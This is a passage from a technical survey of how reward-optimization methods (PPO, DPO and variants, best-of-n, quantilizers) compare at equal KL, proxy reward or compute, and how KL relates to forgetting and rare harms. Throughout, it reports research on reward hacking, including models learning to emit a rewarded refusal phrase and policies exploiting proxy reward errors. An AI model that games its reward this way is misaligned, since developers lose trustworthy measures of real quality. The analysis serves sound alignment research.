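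In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues gave PPO extra tuning and normalized its rewards, but the four target KLs they tested cover only a small part of what a developer can adjust in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues' objection to using checkpoints from unfinished runs also applies to this comparison.

### Is KL a fair budget?

Tang and colleagues call KL an optimization budget and write that it "allows for comparing algorithms in a calibrated way". They took this setup from Gao and colleagues, who had warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. The two positions seem to conflict.

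One reply is that a KL budget limits how far a model may move from the reference model, whereas Gao and colleagues' warning is about using KL to measure optimization effort. We can therefore still ask which method achieves the higher win rate at 10 nats.

Tang and colleagues' main result still holds under this interpretation, because online training had a higher win rate at a given KL, whatever the reason. Online training's higher peak win rate is even more secure, because comparing the best policy from each method doesn't require matching them on KL.

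But the word "calibrated" also suggests that two policies at the same KL have undergone comparable optimization, and their own measurements count against that. Offline training optimizes policies to rank the pairs in the dataset correctly. By the end of training, the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed at or below about 50% yet wrote better responses. The offline policies had therefore optimized harder if judged by accuracy on the fixed pairs, but less hard if judged by win rate. Rafailov and colleagues also found in their 2024 experiments that accuracy on preference pairs had almost no relationship with win rate for DPO and SLiC. Nobody can calibrate KL against optimization effort without an independent measure of effort that applies to both kinds of training.

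Offline training on the shuffled pairs used the same responses, labels and loss as the online run, but it had a lower win rate at the same KL on most datasets. Therefore, neither the KL nor the training data determined how much useful optimization had taken place.

KL also doesn't measure how much computation a method uses. Online training has to generate responses throughout and train a separate preference model, and Tang and colleagues deliberately left this computation out of their comparison. A developer with a fixed computing budget could reasonably prefer the offline method despite its lower curve. In addition, KL counts harmless changes, such as a new opening to a response, as well as harmful ones.

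### Newer methods that change the curve

Since 2025, researchers have tried to get more from offline data by changing how strongly each pair affects training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the density ratios of its two responses. If both responses have become ten times less likely than under the base model, the pair's weight is 0.01. With these weights, an average over the base model's responses equals one over the current policy's, provided the base model can write everything the policy can. The squared term in the loss then acts like a real KL penalty.

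The weights can become very large, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them, which makes the match inexact. They also found that the average density ratio fell during training. As the weights shrink, each pair has less effect and the policy eventually almost stops changing, so the method works partly as automatic early stopping.

The tests used Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. With β = 0.01, DPO and its variants, except one with a chi-squared penalty, reached their best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted method leveled off without a decline at a √KL of about 5.5, or 30 nats, which was less KL than ordinary DPO produced. With β = 0.1, it moved farther from the base model than the other methods and had a higher win rate.

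The values on the KL axis are uncertain because the printed formula for the estimator is k3 with its density ratio inverted. In the toy case where the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the printed formula averages 1.01 nats, while the true KL is 0.368. If the code applied this formula to whole responses, a plotted value of 30 nats would mean a true KL of at most 3.3 nats. If the formula is only a misprint and the code used the correct k3, the true KL is probably about 31 nats. This uncertainty affects the claim that the method uses KL more efficiently, but not the win rates.

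*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β separately for each pair of responses. The method estimates how the gap between the two responses' log probabilities would change if β were slightly smaller or larger, by combining the next-token scores of the current policy and the base model, which DPO already computes. It lowers β for that pair if a smaller value would widen the gap, and raises it if a larger value would. The average of these adjusted values becomes the starting β for the next update.

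On Anthropic's dialogue data, Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with four initial values of β and used a separate preference model, PairRM, as the judge. The best ε-DPO policy had a higher win rate than the best DPO policy. They also tested TR-DPO, which updates the reference model inside the loss during training. TR-DPO moved farther from the original base model and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL. We would expect this if each update of the reference lets the policy move again with no penalty for its earlier movement.

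The larger gains for ε-DPO come from benchmark comparisons that don't hold KL equal. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, ε-DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO. Lee and colleagues found that larger adjustments to β during this training made both forward KL and the win rate rise faster, so part of the gain may come from moving farther from the base model. Both 2025 papers compare only offline methods. They show that changes to the loss can improve on ordinary DPO, but not that offline training can match online training at equal KL.

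## Comparing methods at equal proxy score

Researchers can also compare the gold reward of methods at the same average proxy reward rather than the same KL. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both work by raising the proxy reward, so this reward measures their effect more directly than KL, which also reflects changes that don't affect it. However, two policies can reach the same proxy reward while exploiting the proxy's errors to different degrees.

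### Gold reward plotted against proxy reward

When Gao and colleagues plotted results against proxy reward instead of KL, best-of-n and reinforcement learning (PPO) looked much more alike but still differed. Early in optimization, PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Later, PPO peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. (The PPO curves stop at a proxy score of 1.6 to keep the plot readable.) Which method is better at equal proxy score therefore depends on the score chosen.

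Proxy score can also be a worse guide to gold reward than KL. In the PPO runs, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not change the gold reward. A penalized policy therefore reaches the same proxy reward as an unpenalized one at a lower KL, so it is earlier on the gold curve they share. Its gold reward is lower than the unpenalized policy's if both are before the peak, and higher if both are past it.

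### When the proxy score is enough

Suppose a response's proxy score is S = X + Z, where X is its gold reward and Z is an error. Suppose also that X and Z are independent and normally distributed across the base model's responses, with averages of zero. Responses with a proxy score of s then have an average gold reward of

E[X | S = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

A high score comes partly from quality and partly from lucky error, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, responses that score 3 have an average gold reward of 1.5. Gao and colleagues proved a slightly more general version of this result. They call the effect "regressional Goodhart", a term from an earlier classification of the ways optimizing a proxy can go wrong.

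Best-of-n, tilting and threshold sampling all choose responses by proxy score alone. They change how often each score occurs, but not the mix of responses that share a score, so the formula also holds for the policies they produce. Because the formula is a straight line, a policy's average gold reward depends only on its average proxy reward. If X and Z both have a variance of 1, three policies with the same proxy score compare as follows:

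| Policy | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | 1.74 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| Best-of-20 | 2.05 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| Threshold sampling | 2.55 | 2.64 | 1.32 |

Under these assumptions, proxy score tells us everything about the expected gold reward, and the differences in KL tell us nothing more.

This kind of noise cannot explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw. They suggest that it does explain why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward from the start. Patterns other than a rise followed by a fall are also possible. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), as summarized by Wahi (2026) in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes four patterns: gold reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

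### Why gold reward can differ at the same score

If the relationship between proxy and gold reward is curved, the average proxy score is not enough. Wahi gives an example with five possible responses:

| Response | Base probability | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

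The proxy is roughly right about the three common responses and badly overrates the two rare ones. Wahi compares best-of-n and tilting with a third method, which stands in for changing the prompt. It reweights responses by a fixed feature that is related to the proxy score but not identical to it. At its strongest setting it reaches a proxy reward of 0.79, and we can choose n and β to match:

| Policy | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
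|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-9 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Tilted (β = 0.16) | 1.19 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Reweighted by the feature | 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The three policies have the same proxy score and nearly the same KL, but their gold rewards differ. Best-of-9 returns e, the most overrated response, 4% of the time, compared with 6% for the tilted policy and 11% for the third policy. A gap in gold reward at equal proxy score may therefore mean that two methods exploited the same errors to different degrees, rather than that they found different errors.

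Methods can also exploit different errors, because the noise model describes only the base model's responses. Suppose longer answers increase the error Z but not the gold reward X. Best-of-n would select answers that are somewhat longer and somewhat better. PPO could learn to write longer answers every time, which would raise the proxy score without raising the gold reward.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared a proxy's reliability on ordinary responses with its reliability on responses containing at least one token very unlikely to appear at that point in the proxy's training data. They used PPO to train Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, against a proxy that had learned from an 8-billion-parameter gold model. For each response, they checked whether the proxy and gold models agreed on how it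 compared with the initial model's response to the same prompt. Across three runs, the models agreed on 72% to 76% of the ordinary responses but only 58% to 62% of those with an unlikely token. Responses with an unlikely token became more common as training continued. A method that produces more of them will probably have less gold reward at the same proxy score.

Dai and colleagues also tested an algorithm that holds the proxy reward near a chosen threshold while keeping KL low. They set the threshold by running ordinary PPO several times and finding the proxy score at which gold reward began to fall. The algorithm kept the proxy reward close to the threshold, but gold reward kept changing, which is direct evidence that gold reward can differ at the same proxy score. But the algorithm was unstable and its response lengths varied unpredictably, so gold reward might differ less between steadier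 methods.

Results with different reward models support the same conclusion. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, some reward models did well in best-of-n but lagged in PPO. They were poorly matched to the policy or trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. The reward model errors that matter in PPO apparently differ from those that matter when choosing among a fixed model's samples.

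### One reward model, one scale

Proxy scores are comparable only if every method optimized the same reward model. Gao and colleagues set the base model's average score to zero and rescaled each proxy's scores so that score differences matched the gold model's confidence in its preferences as closely as possible. Aouad and colleagues also measured gains from the base model's average, and they divided every gain by the same standard deviation of gold reward.

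Two proxies in the same units can still differ in accuracy. If gold reward has a variance of 1, a proxy score of 2 predicts a gold reward of 1 when the error variance is 1, but only 0.5 when it is 3. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports experiments consistent with this, in which less of the increase in proxy reward carried over to the true reward when the reward model was less accurate.

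Wahi points out that adding a constant to every proxy score changes the gap between proxy and gold reward without changing which response is preferred under any method. Subtracting the base model's gap removes the constant, but Wahi still recommends reporting the two rewards separately.

Direct preference methods don't fit on this axis at all, because they optimize no external proxy. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), many researchers reuse DPO's implicit reward, β times the log density ratio, to train other models. But this reward contains the policy itself, so every policy has a different one. Averaging it over the policy's own responses gives

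E_π[β log(π/π_base)] = β KL(π ‖ π_base).

Matching DPO policies on their average implicit reward therefore means matching them on β times KL. An average of 1 corresponds to a KL of 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 0.5. The implicit reward is not an independent measure of how hard the policy was optimized.

Researchers could instead score the DPO policy with the reward model that PPO used, but this can favor DPO, which never optimized that model. Suppose the noise model has equal variances and DPO in effect optimizes a different proxy, whose error is independent of the first one's. Each method then loses half of its own proxy gain to error. At a score of 1 on PPO's reward model, PPO policies have a gold reward of 0.5, while DPO policies have a gold reward of 1 because DPO never selected for that model's errors. DPO looks twice as good, although both methods are equally vulnerable to errors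 in what they optimize. In practice, the errors would probably overlap if both methods learned from the same preference pairs, which would shrink DPO's advantage but might not remove it.

Comparing gold reward directly avoids this problem. In tests by Dai and colleagues, a DPO policy beat the initial model in 66% of comparisons and a PPO policy did so in 62%. The DPO policy won only 26% of comparisons against a policy trained with their own algorithm, which discourages tokens unlikely under the preference data. These win rates rank the finished policies but don't measure how well each method uses a given amount of optimization.

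### Algorithms that optimize at different speeds

Matching on proxy score can show whether an algorithm resists reward hacking or merely optimizes more slowly. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three reinforcement learning algorithms on models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions about images and received a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% for GRPO and 67% to 68% for RLOO. For DAPO it fell from 67% in the smallest model to 46% in the largest, slightly below GRPO's. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable.

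In the smallest model, though, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. If a policy gives the refusal phrase in a fraction p of its responses, its average reward is 6p − 1. Two policies with the same average reward therefore give the phrase equally often, whichever algorithm trained them. At an average reward of 2, for example, both give it half the time. They could still differ in which questions they refuse and in the quality of their other answers. Some of GRPO's apparent robustness may come from slower learning, and a developer could get the same effect by stopping RLOO earlier.

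### Matching on samples or compute

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) matches methods by the number of samples. Its "exchange rate" is the smallest n at which best-of-n from the base model is as accurate as a single sample from the trained model. Bhatnagar measured this rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to include the objects, colors and positions named in a prompt. On 398 new prompts, two automatic judges both accepted 41% of the base model's images and 68% of the trained model's.

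If a picker always chose a correct image when there was one, 7.5 images from the base model would match one from the trained model (interpolated between whole numbers). With a vision-language model as the picker, even 32 base images were not enough. The number needed therefore depends on the picker's errors as well as on the two models. On prompts with objects that the training reward could recognize, Bhatnagar also used that reward as the picker. Best-of-16 was then correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single trained image. Both methods used the same proxy here, but the comparison set 16 samples against training without equalizing average proxy reward.

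The result depended on the judge. People rated the images selected by best-of-16 with the vision-language picker correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the trained model's images. The gap was 10.8 points under an automatic judge that resembled the training reward, but best-of-16 led by 0.5 points under one that resembled the picker. The first judge rejected more of the base model's correct images, while the second accepted more of the incorrect images the picker chose. A gold score that shares errors with one method's proxy can therefore favor that method, regardless of which quantity the researchers hold equal.

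The results behind the average also differed sharply between prompts. When a prompt specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, people judged best-of-16 to be 37 points behind the trained model. On the other prompts the two were about level, so no single exchange rate describes both cases.

The exchange rate can be far larger on tasks where good samples are rarer. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compares checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run on writing programs that draw pictures. It estimates that later checkpoints would lose their advantage over an early one only with between a million and a hundred million samples from each. Earlier work on mathematics put that point at a hundred to a thousand samples. The larger figures are extrapolated from fitted lines, and they are not exchange rates in Bhatnagar's sense because both models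 get the same number of samples.

Methods that use the same number of samples can also differ in how much computation they need. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained models by adding random noise to the weights and moving them toward the versions that earned more reward. On an arithmetic puzzle, this method needed fewer samples than PPO or GRPO. It also skips the gradient calculation that PPO and GRPO perform, so learning from each sample takes less computation.

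Whether best-of-n or reinforcement learning uses less compute depends on how many responses the developer will serve. Training takes a large amount of compute once, while best-of-n takes extra compute for every response. Bhatnagar found that best-of-16 took 16.4 times as much computation per prompt as generating one image from the trained model. At that rate, the trained model would save 1,000 GPU-hours over about 134,000 prompts. Its training took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, so it would use less compute overall than best-of-16 after about 267,000 prompts.

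### Three rankings from the same data

An invented example shows how the best method can depend on the basis of comparison. One unit of compute is the amount needed to generate one response from the base model, and each training step takes 1,000 units.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Training cost | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
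| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 16 |
| RL, 100 steps | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 1 |
| RL, 200 steps | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 200,000 | 1 |
| RL, 300 steps | 16.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 300,000 | 1 |

When both methods have moved the model equally far from the base model, at a KL of 1.8 nats, best-of-n has the higher gold reward, 0.8 against 0.5. This comparison might matter to a developer who worries about losing the base model's other qualities, provided KL is a good measure of that loss.

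Comparing methods at equal proxy score shows which one turns more of its measured gain into real gain. This matters to a developer who can see only proxy scores and needs to know how far to trust them. At a proxy reward of 1.8, the two methods tie, each with a real reward of 0.8.

Comparing methods at equal compute tells a developer which one to use for a given workload, but the ranking can change with the workload and the compute available. Suppose the developer has 400,000 units of compute to serve 100,000 responses. That is enough for best-of-4, with a gold reward of 0.5, or for 300 steps of reinforcement learning, with a gold reward of 1.0, so reinforcement learning is better. With 110,000 units and 10,000 responses, the developer can use either 100 training steps, which give 0.5, or best-of-11, which should give between 0.5 and 0.8, so best-of-n is better.

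## Whether equal KL means equal side effects

Developers limit KL partly to protect qualities that the reward doesn't measure, such as skill at other tasks and a low rate of harmful responses. But policies at the same KL can have lost very different amounts of skill, and they can differ even more in how often they give responses that the base model almost never wrote. Comparing methods at equal KL therefore doesn't show which one gains the most reward for the same damage to those qualities.

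### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Best-of-n can't cause this because it doesn't change the model's weights. If a developer uses best-of-n for summaries, the model still answers math questions as it did before. A policy trained to the same KL on summaries may have become worse at math, so best-of-n and a trained policy can have equal KL without equal forgetting.

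KL might still predict forgetting among methods that change the weights, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argued in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task, they used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers or GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They varied the settings to produce dozens of models, which they tested on six unrelated benchmarks, including coding and common-sense reasoning. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO had forgotten much less than those trained with SFT.

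To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues turned to a small image classifier that they could train thousands of times. It first learned to recognize both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. Many different policies could therefore be fully correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing, and fitted a quadratic curve to it for each of several measures of how far the classifier had moved:

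| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| KL | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Shenfeld and colleagues computed all the output measures on digit images, the new task. In the language models, forward KL on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and they attributed the rest to noisy estimates.

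Forward KL was the best predictor, although most reward-KL plots use reverse KL. The two predicted almost equally well for the classifier, but they can differ greatly in other settings.

Several controls support the view that distance matters more than the algorithm. SFT on two arbitrary sets of correct labels produced different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the same curve of forgetting against KL. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused as little forgetting as the reinforcement learning itself. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which fully correct label distribution is closest to the classifier's original predictions; it keeps the correct labels in their original proportions. SFT on labels from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

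They then used the chemistry questions to test whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own responses or because it also learns from wrong ones. An algorithm that used only the model's own correct responses gave results similar to GRPO's. SimPO, a direct preference method that here learned from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect responses, gave results similar to SFT's. At the same accuracy, models trained with SimPO or SFT had moved farther from the base model and forgotten more than those trained with the other two methods.

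A theorem in the same paper offers an explanation. With a pass-or-fail reward and idealized training, policy gradients converge to the lowest-KL policy among those that always succeed. However, the theorem concerns KL rather than forward KL, which is infinite for any policy that never gives a wrong answer the base model sometimes gave.

### Later tests of the link

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar pattern after fine-tuning on grade-school math with a wide range of settings. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL per token grew, but they fell less for larger models at the same KL. So even where KL predicts forgetting for one base model, another model can forget a different amount at the same KL.

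Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. However, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks was only 0.52, which corresponds to 27% of the variation. Four of their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model show how loose the relationship can be:

| Training method | New task | Forward KL (nats) | Average accuracy lost on other tasks (points) |
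|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | General knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | General knowledge | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | Following instructions | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| GRPO | Arithmetic puzzles | 34.9 | 0.9 |

KL grows with response length, so comparisons between tasks are not an entirely fair test of whether it predicts forgetting. But within the general-knowledge task, the policy with three times the KL forgot slightly less. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, which may explain some of the scatter but probably not a gap as large as the one between the first and last rows.

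Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught chat models new facts from documents. For two models, they correlated KL per token on the training documents with the loss of skill at math and instruction following. The four correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 with news-style documents, but three of the four were negative with biomedical documents, the lowest at −0.55. These results are weak evidence either way, because each correlation rests on only a few runs and the biomedical documents caused less forgetting.

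Their results are clearer on which skills suffered, something a single KL value doesn't show. Ordinary fine-tuning mainly damaged math, coding and instruction following, the skills that had improved most in the models' earlier post-training. For three of the four models, the correlation between a skill's earlier improvement and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model, even though its forward KL from the base model was larger. They measured KL on the tasks used to test retention, where one would expect it to be most informative. But they studied only one 3-billion-parameter model and started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so the experiment did not cleanly compare the two methods.

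Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, questioned the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning. They repeated one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns general-knowledge questions. With a high learning rate and large batches, SFT gained 9.3 points on the new task and lost 33.0 on others. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it gained 12.1 points and lost nothing, about the same as GRPO. This fits the idea that distance matters more than the algorithm. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the size of the weight changes nor the training loss distinguished the runs that forgot badly from the others.

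### Which prompts the KL comes from

We can prove a limit on how much a policy forgets a task, but only if we measure KL on that task's prompts. If the task's score lies between 0 and 1, the policy's average score differs from the base model's by at most √(K/2), where K is that KL. This is the earlier cap σ√(2K) with σ = 0.5. *TMS* (2026) and *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both prove limits of this kind. If KL on coding prompts is 0.02 nats, coding accuracy can drop by at most 10 percentage points. The limit allows a drop of up to 50 points at 0.5 nats, and a drop of any size at 2 nats.

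Most reward-KL plots use prompts from the training task. No theorem connects KL on those prompts to KL on others, because a policy could match the base model on every summary and still refuse every coding request. The link that Shenfeld and colleagues found is therefore empirical and might not hold for every model and task.

Luo and colleagues attribute forgetting in models that handle images and text to this mismatch. They trained Qwen models on five tasks in sequence. With GSPO, a relative of GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70% accuracy on each task just after learning it, but 56% across all five at the end. Adding to GRPO a KL penalty measured on the current task reduced learning without reliably improving final accuracy across model sizes. A method that discouraged changes to the weights most involved in earlier tasks reached 67% at the end and kept KL on those tasks much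 lower than GSPO did.

Other experiments with penalties had similar results. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO caused similarly little forgetting with and without a KL penalty, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on news, its math score fell from 50% to 24% without a KL penalty and to 28% with one. With a 3-billion-parameter model, however, the same penalty prevented nearly all of the loss in math.

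Training on the model's own responses does not always prevent forgetting either. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that avoiding forgetting in robot-control models also required a large pretrained model and LoRA, which restricts training to a small set of added weights. Forgetting can also occur within the training task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) followed individual math prompts during reinforcement learning and found that gains on some were increasingly offset by losses on others. Averaging KL or accuracy over prompts hides these losses.

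### The same KL with different worst cases

A loss of skill makes many responses slightly worse. Developers also worry about very harmful responses that the base model almost never gives, and KL is a much poorer guide to these than to a loss of skill.

Suppose the base model writes a particular response once in a billion tries. A policy gives that response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its KL is

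0.1 log(0.1/10⁻⁹) + 0.9 log 0.9 = 1.842 − 0.095 = 1.75 nats.

Best-of-15 has nearly the same KL, 1.77 nats by the usual formula. But it makes no response more than 15 times as likely, while the first policy makes one response 100 million times as likely.

The proof for best-of-n is short. Best-of-n can return a response only if at least one of the n draws produced it. Each draw produces it with its base probability, so the chance that at least one does is at most n times that probability. Therefore

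π(y|x) ≤ n × π_base(y|x) for every response y.

The proof doesn't depend on the reward, so the limit holds even if the proxy gives its highest score to the worst possible response. It also holds for soft best-of-n and any other rule that returns one of n draws, and it applies to whole categories of responses. If one in a million base-model responses contains dangerous medical advice, at most 15 in a million best-of-15 responses do.

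The response with the highest proxy reward nearly reaches the limit on the density ratio if that response is rare. For blockwise best-of-n, the limit rises quickly with the number of blocks, because the factors for successive blocks multiply. In the earlier example with n = 4 and ten blocks, the limit is 4¹⁰, or about a million, compared with 1,600 for ordinary best-of-n with the same upper bound on KL.

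Threshold sampling has the smallest maximum density ratio possible for its KL. KL is an average of log density ratios, so any policy with a KL of K nats must have a density ratio of at least exp(K) for some response. Threshold sampling has the same ratio for every response it returns, 1/w, where w is the fraction of draws that pass. Its KL is therefore log(1/w), and its maximum ratio is exactly exp(K).

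The tilted policy's probability ratio has no such limit when rewards are Gaussian, because exp(r/β) keeps growing with the reward. With a bounded reward the ratio is finite, but it can be enormous for a response whose proxy reward is far too high.

### Quantilizers and the maximum density ratio

The *maximum density ratio* of a policy, M, is the largest factor by which it has raised the probability of any response. It gives a simple guarantee. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm a response does. Every response is at most M times as likely as before, so

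E_π[c] ≤ M × E_base[c].

The developer doesn't have to know what c is or where the proxy goes wrong. If the base model's average harm is low enough, M times that harm is still acceptable.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a proposal for safer AI based on this idea. A *quantilizer* ranks possible actions by a proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution. For language models this is threshold sampling with w = q, so M = 1/q. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the trusted distribution causes a crash once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000.

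Among policies with a maximum density ratio of 1/q, the quantilizer also has the highest average proxy reward. It gives the best-scoring responses the largest ratio allowed, until their probabilities sum to one. The tilted policy likewise has the highest average proxy reward among policies with the same KL.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. If the base model gives harmful advice once in 100 responses, a limit of M = 100 allows a policy that always gives it. The guarantee also covers only one response at a time, so a service that produces a million responses a day from the top 1% could cause an accident up to 100 times a day if the base model causes it once in a million responses.

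### Chi-squared divergence

*Chi-squared divergence* lies between KL and the maximum density ratio. It is the variance of the density ratio over the base model's responses:

χ² = Σ_y π_base(y|x) [π(y|x)/π_base(y|x) − 1]² = E_π[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] − 1.

Like the Rényi divergence of order 2, the χ² divergence depends on the average density ratio, while KL depends on the average logarithm of that ratio. The policy that gives the one-in-a-billion response 10% of the time has a χ² of about 10 million. For best-of-n with improbable responses, χ² = n²/(2n−1) − 1, which is 6.8 at n = 15.

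χ² limits how much the average of any score g can change. Because the density ratio averages 1 over the base model's responses, the change in g equals the covariance between g and the density ratio over those responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of two standard deviations, so

|E_π[g] − E_base[g]| ≤ s√χ²,

where s is the standard deviation of g under the base model. This holds for proxy reward, gold reward or any other score with a finite variance, including many with heavy tails, for which KL gives no cap.

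The χ² limit can also be tighter than the KL cap. In the earlier example, where training raises a success rate from 1% to 50%, χ² is 24.3 and s is 0.0995. This gives a limit of 0.49, which equals the policy's actual gain, while the KL cap was 0.90.

For rare harms the differences are much larger. Suppose the base model gives a harmful response once in a million tries, and we know only one fact about a policy. The last column shows how often the policy could give that response:

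| What we know | Highest possible rate of the harmful response |
|---|---|
| KL is 1.77 nats | 16% |
| χ² is 6.8 | 0.26% |
| Maximum density ratio is 15 | 0.0015% |

All three facts are true of best-of-15, but only the last one gives its real limit.

The choice of measure also changes which method looks best. For Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the reward gains are:

| Held equal | Threshold sampling | Best-of-15 | Tilted policy |
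|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 1.77 nats | 1.49 | 1.74 | 1.88 |
| χ² of 6.8 | 1.63 | 1.74 | 1.43 |
| Maximum density ratio of 15 | 1.94 | 1.74 | 0 |

Each method ranks first on one measure. The tilted policy ranks first at equal KL because it raises the probability of the highest-scoring responses most steeply, which is also why its χ² is 34 at that KL. A limit on the density ratio rules out tilting entirely, because even slight tilting makes the ratio unbounded. A developer who worries mainly about rare harms would rank the three methods in the opposite order from one who worries about KL.

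### Optimizing with a chi-squared penalty

If a developer replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, subtracting (β/2)χ² from the average reward, the best policy's density ratio is (r − λ)/β, or zero where that is negative. Here λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio rises linearly with reward instead of exponentially. At β = 0.1, overrating a response by 1 point adds at most 10 to its density ratio, whereas under a KL penalty the same error can multiply the ratio by 22,000.

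*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), by Huang and colleagues, applies this idea to direct preference training. Its method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss, replacing the log density ratio, log ρ, with ρ + log ρ. The added term matters most when ρ is large. Suppose the loss requires a gap of 10 in this function's value between a rare preferred response and a rejected one whose probability hasn't changed. DPO makes the preferred response about 22,000 times as likely as before, while χPO makes it about 9 times as likely.

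Huang and colleagues proved that, with a well-chosen β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a multiple of

ε√(1 + χ²),

where χ² is the comparison policy's divergence from the base model and ε is the statistical error left by limited preference data. (The full result has further terms for cases where the model can't represent the right policy.) The quantity 1 + χ² is the comparison policy's *coverage*, its average density ratio. A low value means the base model often writes the responses that the comparison policy favors, so the data contain evidence about them. For best-of-15 the square root is 2.8. For the policy that favors a one-in-a-billion response it is about 3,200, so the guarantee says almost nothing about competing with it, although both policies have the same KL.

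The guarantee assumes that the base model wrote the training responses, and χPO doesn't solve every problem with fixed pairs. In the earlier example, where the labels for y₁ and y₂ conflict and there is no data on y₃, any policy that treats y₁ and y₂ equally also minimizes the χPO loss, however often it writes y₃. Still, a chi-squared penalty seems to help in practice, since it prevented DPO's early decline in tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

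### When best-of-n runs out of coverage

Limiting the density ratio to n gives weaker protection against proxy error as n grows. Let ε now be the proxy's root-mean-square error over the base model's responses. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument shows that the average error over an optimized policy's responses is at most ε√(1 + χ²), which is about ε√(n/2) for best-of-n. With ε = 0.1, the proxy can overestimate the average reward of best-of-15 by at most 0.28 and that of best-of-1,000 by at most 2.2.

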